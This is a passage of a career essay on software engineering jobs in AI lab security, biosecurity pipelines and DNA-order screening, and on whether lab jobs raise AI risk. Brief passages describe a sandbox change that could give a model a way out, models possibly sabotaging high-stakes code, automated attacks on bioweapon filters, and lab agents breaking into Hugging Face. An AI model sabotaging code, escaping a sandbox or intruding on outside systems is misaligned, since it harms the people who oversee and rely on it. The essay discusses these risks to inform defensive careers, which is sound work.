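Software engineers can carry over more of their skills from ordinary industry to security than to any of the other three kinds of work. Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* advertisement, online in January 2026, called for five to fifteen or more years of software experience and good programming skills in Python, Go, Rust, C or C++. The recruit would control access to systems, segment networks and secure the build and deployment process, all of which banks and cloud companies also need. Anthropic wanted enthusiasm for AI safety but did not ask for machine learning experience.

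A newcomer from a bank would still have some things to learn. Researchers change their code far more often than a bank changes its payment system, and if she blocks them too often they will look for ways around her. Some of them need to work directly with the weights, so she can't lock everyone out of them. She also has to treat the company's own models as possible intruders. It may be easiest to learn these things on the job, because few courses teach them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships that year but finds very few programmes for AI security. It considers new security programmes promising but says their value depends on how models that are good at hacking change the work.

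### From writing code to design and review

AI coding tools are changing all four kinds of work because they speed up writing code more than checking it. Suppose each engineer on a team writes four changes a day and reviews four by colleagues. At half an hour per change, reviewing takes each engineer two hours. If coding agents let everyone produce 20 changes a day, reviewing them with the same care would take each engineer ten hours. The team would have to review less carefully, automate some of the checking or produce fewer changes.

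Something similar happened with Anthropic's training environments, which by spring 2026 the company was producing faster than its systems could check them. A person had to judge each one that the monitors flagged, and problems began to arrive faster than staff could fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them. Anthropic doesn't say that coding tools caused the backlog, but this is the clearest example so far of a lab having to halt part of its work because checking had fallen behind.

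The most serious faults are often hard to find by reading the new code alone. Suppose an agent changes a sandbox so that a model can download a software library it needs. The five-line change works and passes every test, but the server that supplies the library can reach the internet, so the model may now have a way out. A reviewer would spot this only if she knew how the systems fit together and thought to check what else the server was connected to. Engineers usually learn to check such things by running large systems and dealing with their failures, which is one reason employers now prefer experienced people and hire fewer juniors.

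Reviewers of AI-written code also have to consider that the model may have introduced a fault deliberately. Anthropic says that people increasingly rely on its models to write high-stakes code, and it regularly examines whether a model might sabotage that work. It judges the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low but not negligible. A safety team might therefore want two people to approve any change to the monitoring system, even if it lets an automatic check approve a dashboard's new colour scheme.

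Design matters more for the same reason. An engineer who decides in advance which parts of a system may communicate, and writes down what must never happen, leaves less for reviewers to catch. After its freeze, Anthropic required every training environment to follow an agreed specification. A coding agent could have drafted that specification, but people still had to decide which kinds of cheating it should rule out.

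Checking may not remain human work, though. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders it had paid to do the same. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic was evaluating its own system, and it is easier to score whether an attack gets past a filter than whether a design is sound. Even so, the ability to find known kinds of flaw may soon be no more useful on its own than the ability to write code quickly.

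## What software engineers do in biosecurity

Software engineers in biosecurity mostly build and run data systems, alongside biologists who interpret the results. Some help detect new outbreaks early, some write software that checks DNA orders, and others test what information AI models can provide about dangerous biology. SecureBio, the nonprofit that monitors wastewater, has two teams. Its detection team began at MIT in 2021 as the Nucleic Acid Observatory and was renamed SecureBio Detection in March 2026. The other team, SecureBio AI, evaluates AI models.

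### From sewage to a warning

An ordinary laboratory test for a virus uses probes that bind only to a genome chosen in advance, so it often misses new viruses. Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that metagenomic sequencing breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and reads them, whatever their source.

Kaufman, who leads the detection team, told a defence conference that he worries most about a "stealth" pandemic, in which a virus spreads widely before it causes distinctive symptoms. He compared it to a faster-moving HIV. By the time doctors noticed a cluster of strange cases, a large share of the population would already have the virus.

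A sample goes through six steps on its way to a warning:

1. Collection. The wastewater network covered twenty American cities at the end of October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. In Boston, staff also ask people in busy places to swab their noses, and collect about 30 swabs an hour.

2. Sequencing. Laboratory staff extract the DNA and RNA, concentrate the viruses and load the material into a machine that turns it into text. For wastewater, the machine reads each fragment from both ends, which gives a "read pair".

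3. Cleaning. Software discards poor-quality reads and trims off the artificial stretches of DNA that the laboratory added.

4. Matching. The software compares the remaining reads with the genomes of known viruses that infect people. By March 2026 the network had found measles 21 times, including a single case in an area of more than a million people, according to SecureBio (2026).

5. Flagging. The software picks out reads in which part of a known virus's genome joins something that doesn't belong there, which suggests genetic engineering.

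6. Review. An AI model deals with the clear-cut flags and people examine the rest. If the threat looks real, the team or one of its partners tells public health officials.

Software engineers mostly work on the steps after sequencing, and much of the work would be familiar to anyone who has maintained a large data pipeline. For example, part of one team's flagging program used an inefficient algorithm, whose running time rose from seconds to hours as the data grew. The team cut this to a few minutes and, over the same winter, added automated tests, reduced memory use and wrote a formal description of every output file.

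Some problems are closer to research. The Nucleic Acid Observatory has tried to find any genetic sequence that is growing exponentially, without knowing in advance what it is, because the sequences of a spreading pathogen almost inevitably become more common. Its *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) describes a test on 84 billion read pairs from one city. The program found growing sequences, but so many were short that the next stage, which pieces them together into longer ones, could not process them all. The team turned to methods it could have ready sooner.

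#### False alarms

In an early test, the flagging system raised 14 alerts from 35 billion read pairs. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* reports that 13 were false positives that reviewers could dismiss quickly. The other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. Kaufman thinks a similar HIV-derived find came from lab contamination, since scientists commonly use such sequences to carry genes into cells. Even a harmless find shows that the system can spot engineering in real sewage. When the team deliberately added virus particles with engineered genomes to sewage, the system achieved 79 to 89 percent of the best possible performance.

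By July 2025 the system had processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 groups of reads, or about one for every two billion read pairs. At that rate, today's volume would produce roughly 23 flagged groups a week. An expert has to judge each one, and the same experts also improve the detection methods. The two SecureBio teams therefore built a tool that gives a frontier AI model the flagged reads, a search engine for known sequences and a set of rules for judging the reads. The tool has cut the human workload by about 80 percent.

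### What faster processing is worth

In June 2026, Kaufman expected his team's volume of 50 billion read pairs a week to more than double within a year. Processing a batch took about twelve hours, and his target was two. Meeting it would require a sixfold speedup, or twelvefold if the batch doubled in size. Kaufman calls the problem "massively parallel", meaning that many machines can each process a share of the reads, and thinks that less than an hour should be possible. The engineer's job includes finding the steps that are harder to divide and keeping cloud costs down.

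The volume has to be large because sewage contains so little of any one human virus. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a measure called RA(1%), the fraction of reads that come from a pathogen when 1 percent of people have it or have recently caught it. For the virus that causes covid, Kaufman's team estimates about one in ten million, so a wastewater sample with a billion reads would contain about 100 from that virus. Influenza reads are ten to a hundred times rarer, so the same sample would contain between one and ten. At the same level of infection, about one read in 5,000 would come from the covid virus in a pool of nasal swabs from 200 people, but those 200 people have to be persuaded to give a swab.

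Suppose, for illustration, that a new virus makes up one in a billion read pairs. The whole network would pick up about 50 of its read pairs a week, or two or three per city if twenty cities contributed equally. Most would come from unaltered parts of the genome and would not trigger the engineering alarm, which needs a read that crosses a join. This is one reason to also develop methods that detect growth, which can use many more of the reads.

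More sequencing would help, but it is expensive. The list price Kaufman gives works out to about $900 per billion read pairs, so sequencing 50 billion a week would cost around $45,000 a week, or $2.3 million a year, excluding sample collection and salaries. Detecting a virus when one person in 1,000 has had it, instead of one in 100, takes ten times as much data. He thinks a system that could do this would cost about $10 million a year, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

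The value of speed depends on how fast the virus spreads. If infections double every three days, as another illustration, a warning that arrives ten hours earlier comes when there are about 9 percent fewer infections. That is a real gain, but processing is only a small part of the delay. It usually takes about fourteen days to get from collecting a sample to a result, so saving ten hours shortens the wait by only 3 percent. The network's record in March 2026 was seven days, for a measles sample collected on the 9th and reported to a local health partner on the 16th.

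The OpenAI Foundation has since given the team $17.2 million, partly to bring the total down to three days, according to SecureBio's *Building a Three Day Early Warning*. On the same assumption about doubling, a warning eleven days earlier would come after about 92 percent fewer infections. Most of those eleven days have to be cut from transport, laboratory work and sequencing. But software matters more as the other steps speed up, because twelve hours of processing would be a sixth of a three-day total.

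Somebody also has to act on a fast warning. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) points out that every metagenomic surveillance system faces the same questions after a detection, such as who decides whether it is contamination or the next pandemic, and who has the authority to respond. If officials take a week to agree, they lose far more time than engineers saved by speeding up the pipeline. Software can help a little, for example with reports that show officials the evidence clearly. SecureBio has automated the reports it sends to partners.

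### Screening DNA orders

A scientist can order DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier as text, and receive the molecule by post. Before making the DNA, the supplier carries out synthesis screening. It checks the customer's identity and whether they have a plausible use for the order, and its software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews it and may ask the customer for an explanation or refuse the order.

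False alarms are a large part of the engineering problem. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so an innocent order can look suspicious. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 sequences a day and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of them. If a specialist spends 20 minutes on each, the day's 100 false alarms take 33 hours, which is more than four people's full-time work. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, one person could finish before lunch. (The figures are invented.)

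Suppliers compete on price and delivery time, so those that screen carefully are at a disadvantage to those that don't. Kaufman said in a talk that dozens of companies offer synthesis and many screen inadequately. Better software could get some of those that find screening too slow or expensive to do it properly, but suppliers that don't care about the risk may do so only if the law requires it.

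Screening also has to deal with split orders, in which a buyer divides a sequence so that no single order looks worrying. Detecting them requires analysing orders together, sometimes across competing companies that have promised to keep their customers' designs secret. Engineers who have worked at banks may recognise the problem, because banks look for payments split to stay under a reporting limit. The programme of a 2026 IEEE workshop included a benchmark for detecting split orders, so researchers are still working out how to measure how well systems detect them.

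SecureDNA addresses the secrecy problem by letting suppliers check orders without revealing their customers' designs. According to SecureBio, it started as a collaboration between academics and developers in the United States, China and Europe, and is now an independent Swiss foundation that offers its screening free. It also serves makers of DNA-printing machines. This will matter more as laboratories buy machines to print DNA themselves, because no supplier then sees the order and the check has to run with the machine. The work suits engineers with a background in cryptography or security, and 80,000 Hours's 2022 review singled out SecureDNA for its focus on security.

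IBBIS, an international nonprofit that promotes safeguards in the life sciences, offers a free, open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism. It also does a good deal of work besides software, such as the six sessions at a global health conference reported in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (2026). Companies such as Aclid and Battelle sell screening software, and some large suppliers have written their own.

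None of these tools will stop everyone. In SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio* (January 2024), SecureBio expected people to eventually find ways round screening, but claimed that it still makes dangerous DNA much harder to get. It seems right to judge screening by how much difficulty it adds. A check that stops most careless or unskilled attempts is worth having, especially if AI gives more people the confidence to try.

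### Testing what AI models know about biology

Several AI companies use outside tests to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in the documents they publish with new models, according to SecureBio's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity*. In February 2026, SecureBio announced that the European Commission had selected it to develop biological evaluations.

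Biologists write the test questions and decide what counts as a good answer. The engineer runs the questions on each new AI model, often before its release and to a tight deadline, using an open-source Python framework called Inspect. She passes strange results to the experts, maintains the code and the results dashboard, and outlines the reports that go to AI companies.

The scores need careful checking, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, refuses 30 and answers 60 of the other 70 correctly. If the scoring program counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 60 percent. Its score on the questions it attempted is 86 percent, which is a better guide to what someone could learn by getting round the refusals. An engineer can notice this without knowing any virology, because the transcripts show 30 nearly identical refusals.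 She would need a biologist to tell her whether an answer marked wrong was a correct but unusual method.

Refusals also need testing, with harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, to catch a model that refuses too much. SecureBio published BioTIER, a way of measuring biological safeguards, in July 2026, according to Simplify, a jobs site that reproduces company news.

SecureBio once did this work with very few engineers. In January 2024 it told SoGive, which advises donors, that it had one software engineer in-house and that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, was leading the work on computing infrastructure.

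The labs also hire separately for biological expertise and software engineering. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised for analysts to stop its models helping people build weapons. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company wanted expertise in subjects such as biology and that the work is not coding. The safeguards jobs are a better fit for a software engineer who wants to reduce biological misuse at a lab.

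### Startups and nonprofits

Venture-funded companies have begun to recruit for similar work. According to Built In NYC's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems*, Valthos builds software that analyses biological sequences and helps design medical countermeasures, and aims to sell it to governments and life-science organisations. Some of its founding engineers came from Palantir and DeepMind.

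Red Queen Bio uses AI models and laboratory experiments to look for new biological threats and prepare defences. It plans to develop medical countermeasures in advance, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on its first funding round, says the company also works with frontier labs.

These companies can raise money quickly, but they need customers. Governments are the obvious market for pandemic prevention, but they buy slowly. Simplify's *Valthos* page claims that a database of federal contracts listed no contracts for the company in September 2026, almost a year after it announced its funding, although it had eight open jobs in November. Such a database can miss subcontracts and secret work, so an applicant should ask the company who is paying. If governments don't buy, a startup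 may turn to drug companies, and an engineer who joined to prevent pandemics could instead be speeding up ordinary drug development.

A nonprofit can't hire until a donor agrees. For some time, Kaufman had to turn away engineers he would have liked to recruit. In *Software Engineering at SecureBio*, Kaufman (2025) recalled telling them that he didn't know when he would be hiring, because it depended on "funding and some strategy questions". Someone who asked in 2024 and gave up may therefore have been a good candidate. By October 2025, when he wrote this, SecureBio was advertising two software jobs that required no biology background, one on each team. It advertised two more on the detection team in June 2026.

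OpenAI has links to all three organisations. It led Red Queen Bio's $15 million round and backed Valthos. *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (Seetharaman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was to receive shares in Red Queen Bio because he had invested in the company it came from. OpenAI said he took no part in approving the deal. The OpenAI Foundation's grant went to SecureBio's detection team, but SecureBio's other team tests OpenAI's models. An engineer who wants to do independent evaluations should ask SecureBio how it keeps the two teams separate, and shouldn't assume that a nonprofit has fewer conflicts of interest than a startup.

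### How much biology an engineer needs

Most of the software jobs don't require biology, though some employers prefer it. The table also includes Anthropic's analyst job, for comparison.

| Job | Biology the employer asked for |
|---|---|
| SecureBio, pipeline and cloud infrastructure engineers (Kaufman) | None |
| SecureBio, software engineer for AI evaluations | A life-science background is a bonus |
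| Valthos, software engineer | Experience with biological sequences is a bonus |
| SecureBio, bioinformatics engineer | Ideally both bioinformatics and software, but great strength in one is enough |
| Anthropic, analyst for biological harm (Constantin) | Real-world expertise |

Valthos' *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement for software engineers required experience with distributed systems and full-stack web development. The company leaves most of the biology to others. Its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement for a computational biologist covers choosing biological datasets, designing laboratory experiments and working with the software engineers on tools.

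The evaluations job is the most open to newer engineers. The field generally prefers senior people, but SecureBio asked for only one or two years of professional experience and offered correspondingly lower pay.

Software engineers with no biology background could qualify for SecureBio's advertised *Bioinformatics Engineer* job, which required expertise in at least three of nine areas, including Python, cloud computing and good testing habits. But the bioinformatics engineer whom SecureBio announced in March 2026 had a degree in biological engineering and had designed enzymes at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. This is only one hire, and nobody outside SecureBio knows who else applied, but a candidate with both skills has an obvious advantage when an employer will accept either. An engineer with no biology background would probably have better odds at the jobs that don't list biology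 as a skill.

An engineer doing the pipeline work can learn enough biology on the job. She needs to know what a read is, why the same fragment can appear twice, and how a trace of DNA from one sample can end up in another. Kaufman previously worked on web performance and advertising software, and learned the field by reading and by asking people in it what was missing.

Kaufman doesn't recommend going into cybersecurity as a route to biosecurity. In *Exploring a career pivot from big tech*, an engineer at a large technology company wondered whether to do this, and Kaufman replied that the mindset carries over but most of the skills in each field are specific to it. He added that biosecurity projects nearly always need some cybersecurity. People who are already security engineers therefore have a skill that these projects can use.

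### Whether biologists and hardware engineers are needed more

There is a good case that biosecurity needs people with other skills more than programmers. When the detection team received new funding in the summer of 2025, it first advertised for people in partnerships, response, virology and laboratory management (Nucleic Acid Observatory, *The NAO is Hiring for Partnerships, Response, Virology, and Wet Lab Management*). Only one of the five recruits SecureBio announced the following March had a mainly computational job. Most of the fourteen-day delay comes from physical work that better code won't shorten much.

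Stopping an outbreak also takes equipment. *Biosecurity needs engineers and materials scientists*, a post on an effective altruism forum, calls above all for people who could improve protective equipment and buildings, for example with better masks or cleaner indoor air. SecureBio has worked on masks and on a type of ultraviolet light that makes airborne viruses harmless, but it isn't currently pursuing either. HELGEN, a startup that builds devices for detecting pathogens, advertised for a "Biosecurity Engineer", but it wanted experience in DNA purification, airborne particles or new hardware, so the job would not have suited a web developer.

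This is a strong argument about whom the field should hire next, but a weaker one about what a software engineer should do, because she can't become a virologist in a year. She needs to know whether the field has useful work that she could do better than a biologist could. SecureBio evidently thinks it does, because it advertised its first two software jobs of this kind only two months after the laboratory ones. The amount of data has kept growing since. Kaufman joined partly because he thought the group had good scientists but was too academic, with too little experience of building things and moving quickly.

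The objection is correct about the number of jobs. SecureBio has advertised a handful of software jobs in the past year, and the field is too small to hire many of the engineers who want to join it. Engineers who have also built physical devices have more options. SecureBio, for example, is looking at automating parts of its laboratory work, where most of the delay occurs.

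## Whether a job at a lab lowers or raises the risk

The main objection to working at a frontier lab is that the job may help cause the catastrophe the engineer wants to prevent. The argument has four steps:

1. The labs are trying to build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Most jobs at a lab help it build those systems sooner.
3. If the systems arrive sooner, everyone has less time to prepare for them.
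4. So most jobs at a lab raise the risk of a catastrophe.

80,000 Hours calls this simple argument "very powerful", but counts some lab jobs among the best jobs for reducing the risk. It thinks that some lab jobs barely speed up AI, and that speeding up AI isn't always harmful. Its review of lab jobs is still the fullest balanced treatment.

Some of the labs' safety staff accept that the danger is real. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which could emerge if AI systems start designing better ones. An engineer who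 finds this far-fetched can dismiss the objection, but she also has much less reason to take a job in AI safety.

### Which jobs speed up AI

80,000 Hours believes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at labs speed up AI progress. Some engineers do this directly by training larger models. Others do it indirectly by building products whose sales attract investors and fund the next model. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid both kinds of job, along with sales, marketing and fundraising, unless they are enthusiastic about the company as a force for good.

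Safety work can also speed up AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. This gave researchers a way to control models, but it also made the models far more useful and so arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still lowers the risk overall, though it says people disagree sharply about which research does so.

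Engineers on safety teams can choose work that adds little to a model's commercial value. Encrypting the model weights doesn't make the model better at writing code, and a test for hidden deception may only give the company a reason to delay a release. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably does add commercial value, because customers will pay for it. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems does good however responsible the company is, but it doesn't think this is true of a communications job.

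One part of the review is out of date. It ranks building larger models as the work most likely to speed up AI, ahead of fine-tuning a trained model or building applications on it. That was reasonable in 2024, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so an engineer who improves the company's coding product also speeds up the colleagues building the next model. In its effect on the pace of AI, a job on a coding agent now seems closer to model training than to ordinary product work.

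One engineer is likely to raise or lower the risk only slightly. If Anthropic's 3,000 or so technical staff all contributed equally to progress, one more would bring a year's results forward by about three hours. The true figure could be lower, since a shortage of chips also limits progress, or much higher for someone who finds a better way to train models. A safety engineer's work is also a small share of a large effort, so the three hours can only be judged against what she would contribute to safety.

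### Whether a later arrival is safer

Delay could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose every lab stopped training new models for two years while the number of AI chips doubled each year. The labs would restart with four times the computing power, and improvements that would have taken two years might arrive within months. Researchers would have less time to study each generation of models before the next one. 80,000 Hours calls this a "hardware overhang".

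OpenAI has made a related argument for developing and releasing models quickly, that society can adapt better to a series of small steps than to one large one. 80,000 Hours replies that Sam Altman's large projects to expand computing power are hard to reconcile with this reasoning, although they don't refute it.

The overhang argument also assumes that chipmakers would keep expanding if AI progress slowed, but the labs pay for much of that expansion. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If slower progress made labs and their investors more cautious, the labs would order fewer chips, and the overhang would be smaller.

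The value of extra time depends on what people do with it. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause after GPT-2, an early, weak language model, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers he knows, and now thinks six more months could be decisive. If he is right, bringing powerful AI forward by a month does more harm near the end of its development than it did in 2019.

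Another reply to the objection is that a careful company in the lead may be better than a careless one. A leading company can show its rivals how to test for danger, and governments may listen to its warnings. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's first "responsible scaling policy", in 2023, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. The effect of a careful company's progress on its rivals is less clear. The company may take chips, staff and investment that they would have used, or it may provoke them to go faster.

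Even if this argument is sound, it supports working only for the most careful company, and an engineer's offer may come from a different one. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that people often judge a company by its "good vibes". He would instead look at specific decisions, such as whether the leaders kept a commitment when that meant giving something up.

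### How the advice has changed

80,000 Hours last made a major revision to its review in August 2024, more than two years ago, and its advice became warier. In the 2023 version, it wrote that many jobs that advance AI capabilities, especially junior ones, "will not be harmful, and could be beneficial", and it counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety among the main advantages of working there. In the 2024 version, it advises against most such jobs and treats influence on the company as a bonus.

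80,000 Hours has also come to expect powerful AI sooner. In its review, 80,000 Hours said that the companies could succeed in the next few decades. In 2025, when it changed its strategy to focus on AI, it thought they could plausibly build artificial general intelligence by 2030. On that timeline, an engineer who takes a harmful job to prepare for a better one has less time to use what she learns, so the harmful job is harder to justify.

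Todd's short answer in May 2026 was still "it's complicated". He considers the labs some of the best places in the world for technical safety research, partly because staff can take an idea all the way into the product. He also named Redwood Research as an outside group that had done pioneering work. He thinks people disagree about lab jobs mostly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether alignment research can prevent it.

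### People who reject all lab work, and staff who defend it

Some critics think that even safety staff should not work at frontier labs. They argue that safety teams make the models easier to sell and the company more respectable, while superintelligence will arrive too soon for anyone to make it safe. If only a halt to development would help, an engineer is badly placed to campaign for one while her employer depends on continuing.

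Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, is quoted by Zvi as saying that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 percent. Soares says people would immediately close a bridge if its engineers disagreed like that. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accepts that the company understands the danger, but thinks it has talked itself into a "hubristic gamble" because it believes nobody else would act responsibly.

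Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president, now works at Anthropic and defends doing so. He thinks a leading company can develop cheap safety measures that others will copy, compete for staff by being more responsible, and tell the world what its models can do. In an interview that Wiblin summarised, he said that humanity was handling the arrival of powerful AI about as badly as possible, but he gave roughly even odds of a good outcome even if humanity stays reckless.

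Karnofsky also rejects the idea that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to slow down together but each does better by racing. If rivals don't want to slow down, Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone. Employees who signed a letter in July 2026, described below, blamed competitive pressure for the companies' reluctance to slow down. This counts somewhat against his view, but those employees don't decide what their companies do.

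The critics' case is strongest against model-training and product jobs. Their case against safety jobs depends on the claim that technical work can't succeed in time, which nobody has established. Still, Hubinger concedes that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't on track to find one. Todd would like some people to build support for an international pause and others to prepare in case it never happens. That seems sensible for the field, but one engineer can usually do only one at a time.

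### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Labs get so many applicants that an engineer may think somebody will do a harmful job whether or not she takes it. 80,000 Hours finds this argument unconvincing. If a lab chooses her, it probably expects her to do the work better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she may do more harm than that candidate would.

The example below uses invented units, with negative numbers for reductions in risk and positive numbers for increases. In a safety role, the engineer's safeguards lower the risk by 10 units but also speed up AI enough to raise it by 2, so her net effect is −8. The next candidate would build weaker safeguards, with a net effect of −6. In a model-training role, she would raise the risk by 10 units and the next candidate would raise it by 9. The last column supposes that she would also catch dangerous faults that the next candidate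 would miss, so she would raise the risk by only 7.

| | Safety role | Model training | Model training, with extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the engineer's work | −8 | +10 | +7 |
| Effect of the next candidate's work | −6 | +9 | +9 |
| Her impact if she takes the next candidate's place | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Her impact if the lab would hire both | −8 | +10 | +7 |

Being replaceable reduces the harm she does by taking the ordinary model-training job, but taking it is a benefit only if she does less harm than the next candidate and also keeps that candidate out. If the chance that she keeps the other candidate out is p, her expected impact in the last column is 7 − 9p, which falls below zero only when p is above about 78 percent. That seems unlikely at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. 80,000 Hours interprets the labs' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short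 of talent, so another good engineer probably adds to the work that gets done.

The safety role can also raise risk. If the safeguards let the lab release a powerful model much earlier, the earlier release might add 12 units of risk instead of 2, and her work would then raise risk by 2 units overall. Hiring her would still reduce risk if the next candidate's safeguards would bring the release forward just as much but protect people less. But if the lab would hire both, she would increase the risk. An applicant for a safeguards job should therefore ask whether the team can delay a launch or only help it happen.

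The example leaves out what the next candidate does when he doesn't get the job. If he joins another lab's model-training team, some of the acceleration moves there. 80,000 Hours adds that most people think it is wrong to do seriously harmful work even if somebody else would have done it, a moral objection that doesn't depend on these numbers.

Another argument for taking a harmful job is that it can be temporary. One adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more capabilities researcher would add 1/6,000 to that number, while the experience could make that person much more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical jobs, but doesn't reject it outright. An engineer who trains frontier models probably does more to speed them up than the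 average conference author does, so the comparison likely understates the harm of lab jobs.

### What staff could change in 2026

#### Anthropic's revised policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy that rivals had imitated. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

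An engineer who joined because of the old pledge had no way to hold the company to it. If rivals copied the first policy, they may copy the weaker one too. But the change doesn't show that Anthropic will never stop, or that its safety staff have no effect on individual systems.

#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including some senior executives, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the day after its publication in July 2026 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

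Zvi reproduces an early count that compares the number of signatures from each company with its headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn seems to overstate headcounts, so the true shares may be a little higher. The count was made within hours of publication, so people who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree.

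The letter shows that employees of rival companies can agree publicly on something their employers find hard to do alone. It is weak evidence that engineers can overrule their leaders, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. An engineer who trains models and feels that way can do little about it without leaving or doing the job badly.

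#### The pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training. Altman said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the part of the pause that covered reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy lasted two weeks. Anthropic also paused some training and evaluations that summer.

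These pauses show that labs can stop profitable work when their own systems misbehave. They are weaker evidence that ordinary persuasion works, because both companies were reacting to embarrassing security failures. Both were also said to be working on more powerful models (Fortune, 2026), so the pauses were not a general slowdown.

An engineer may have more influence than usual during a pause if training can't restart until her team has fixed the problem. She could try to make that influence permanent by building weekly checks that a model must pass before work continues, which would probably have more effect than making a good argument in a meeting.

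#### The resignations

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, specialising in training new models on huge amounts of data. He was leaving the kind of job that most clearly speeds up AI, so his departure is weak evidence about safety jobs. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted regulation, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

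*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which chief executives then added to by calling for a slowdown. Coxon was only partly responsible, because the security failures and the employees' letter came first. But he may well have had more influence by leaving than by training models for another year. Few people who resign get that much attention, so it would be a mistake to join a lab planning to do the same.

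Mrinank Sharma's departure in February 2026 is more relevant to someone considering safety work. He led safeguards research at Anthropic, and he suggested in his resignation letter that it was hard to ensure the company's principles guided its actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week, objected to advertising in ChatGPT, a serious concern but one that has little to do with catastrophe.

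People who leave a lab can try to reduce risk in ways other than public warnings. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab staff that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. Employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. After leaving, Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded a group that forecasts AI progress. None of these examples involves an ordinary software engineer, so they show what is possible more than what is likely.

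#### The listing

Anthropic's stock market listing left its founders with enough votes to stop outside shareholders from forcing the company to go faster, but it gave individual engineers no more power.

The financial pressure comes from Anthropic's spending commitments. It has promised to spend $895 billion and owes nearly $70 billion of that within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It has enough cash to cover that, but during a long pause it would be paying for computers that brought in much less revenue. A delay recommended by a safety engineer would therefore cost Anthropic more now than when the company was small.

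### Shares, secrecy and colleagues

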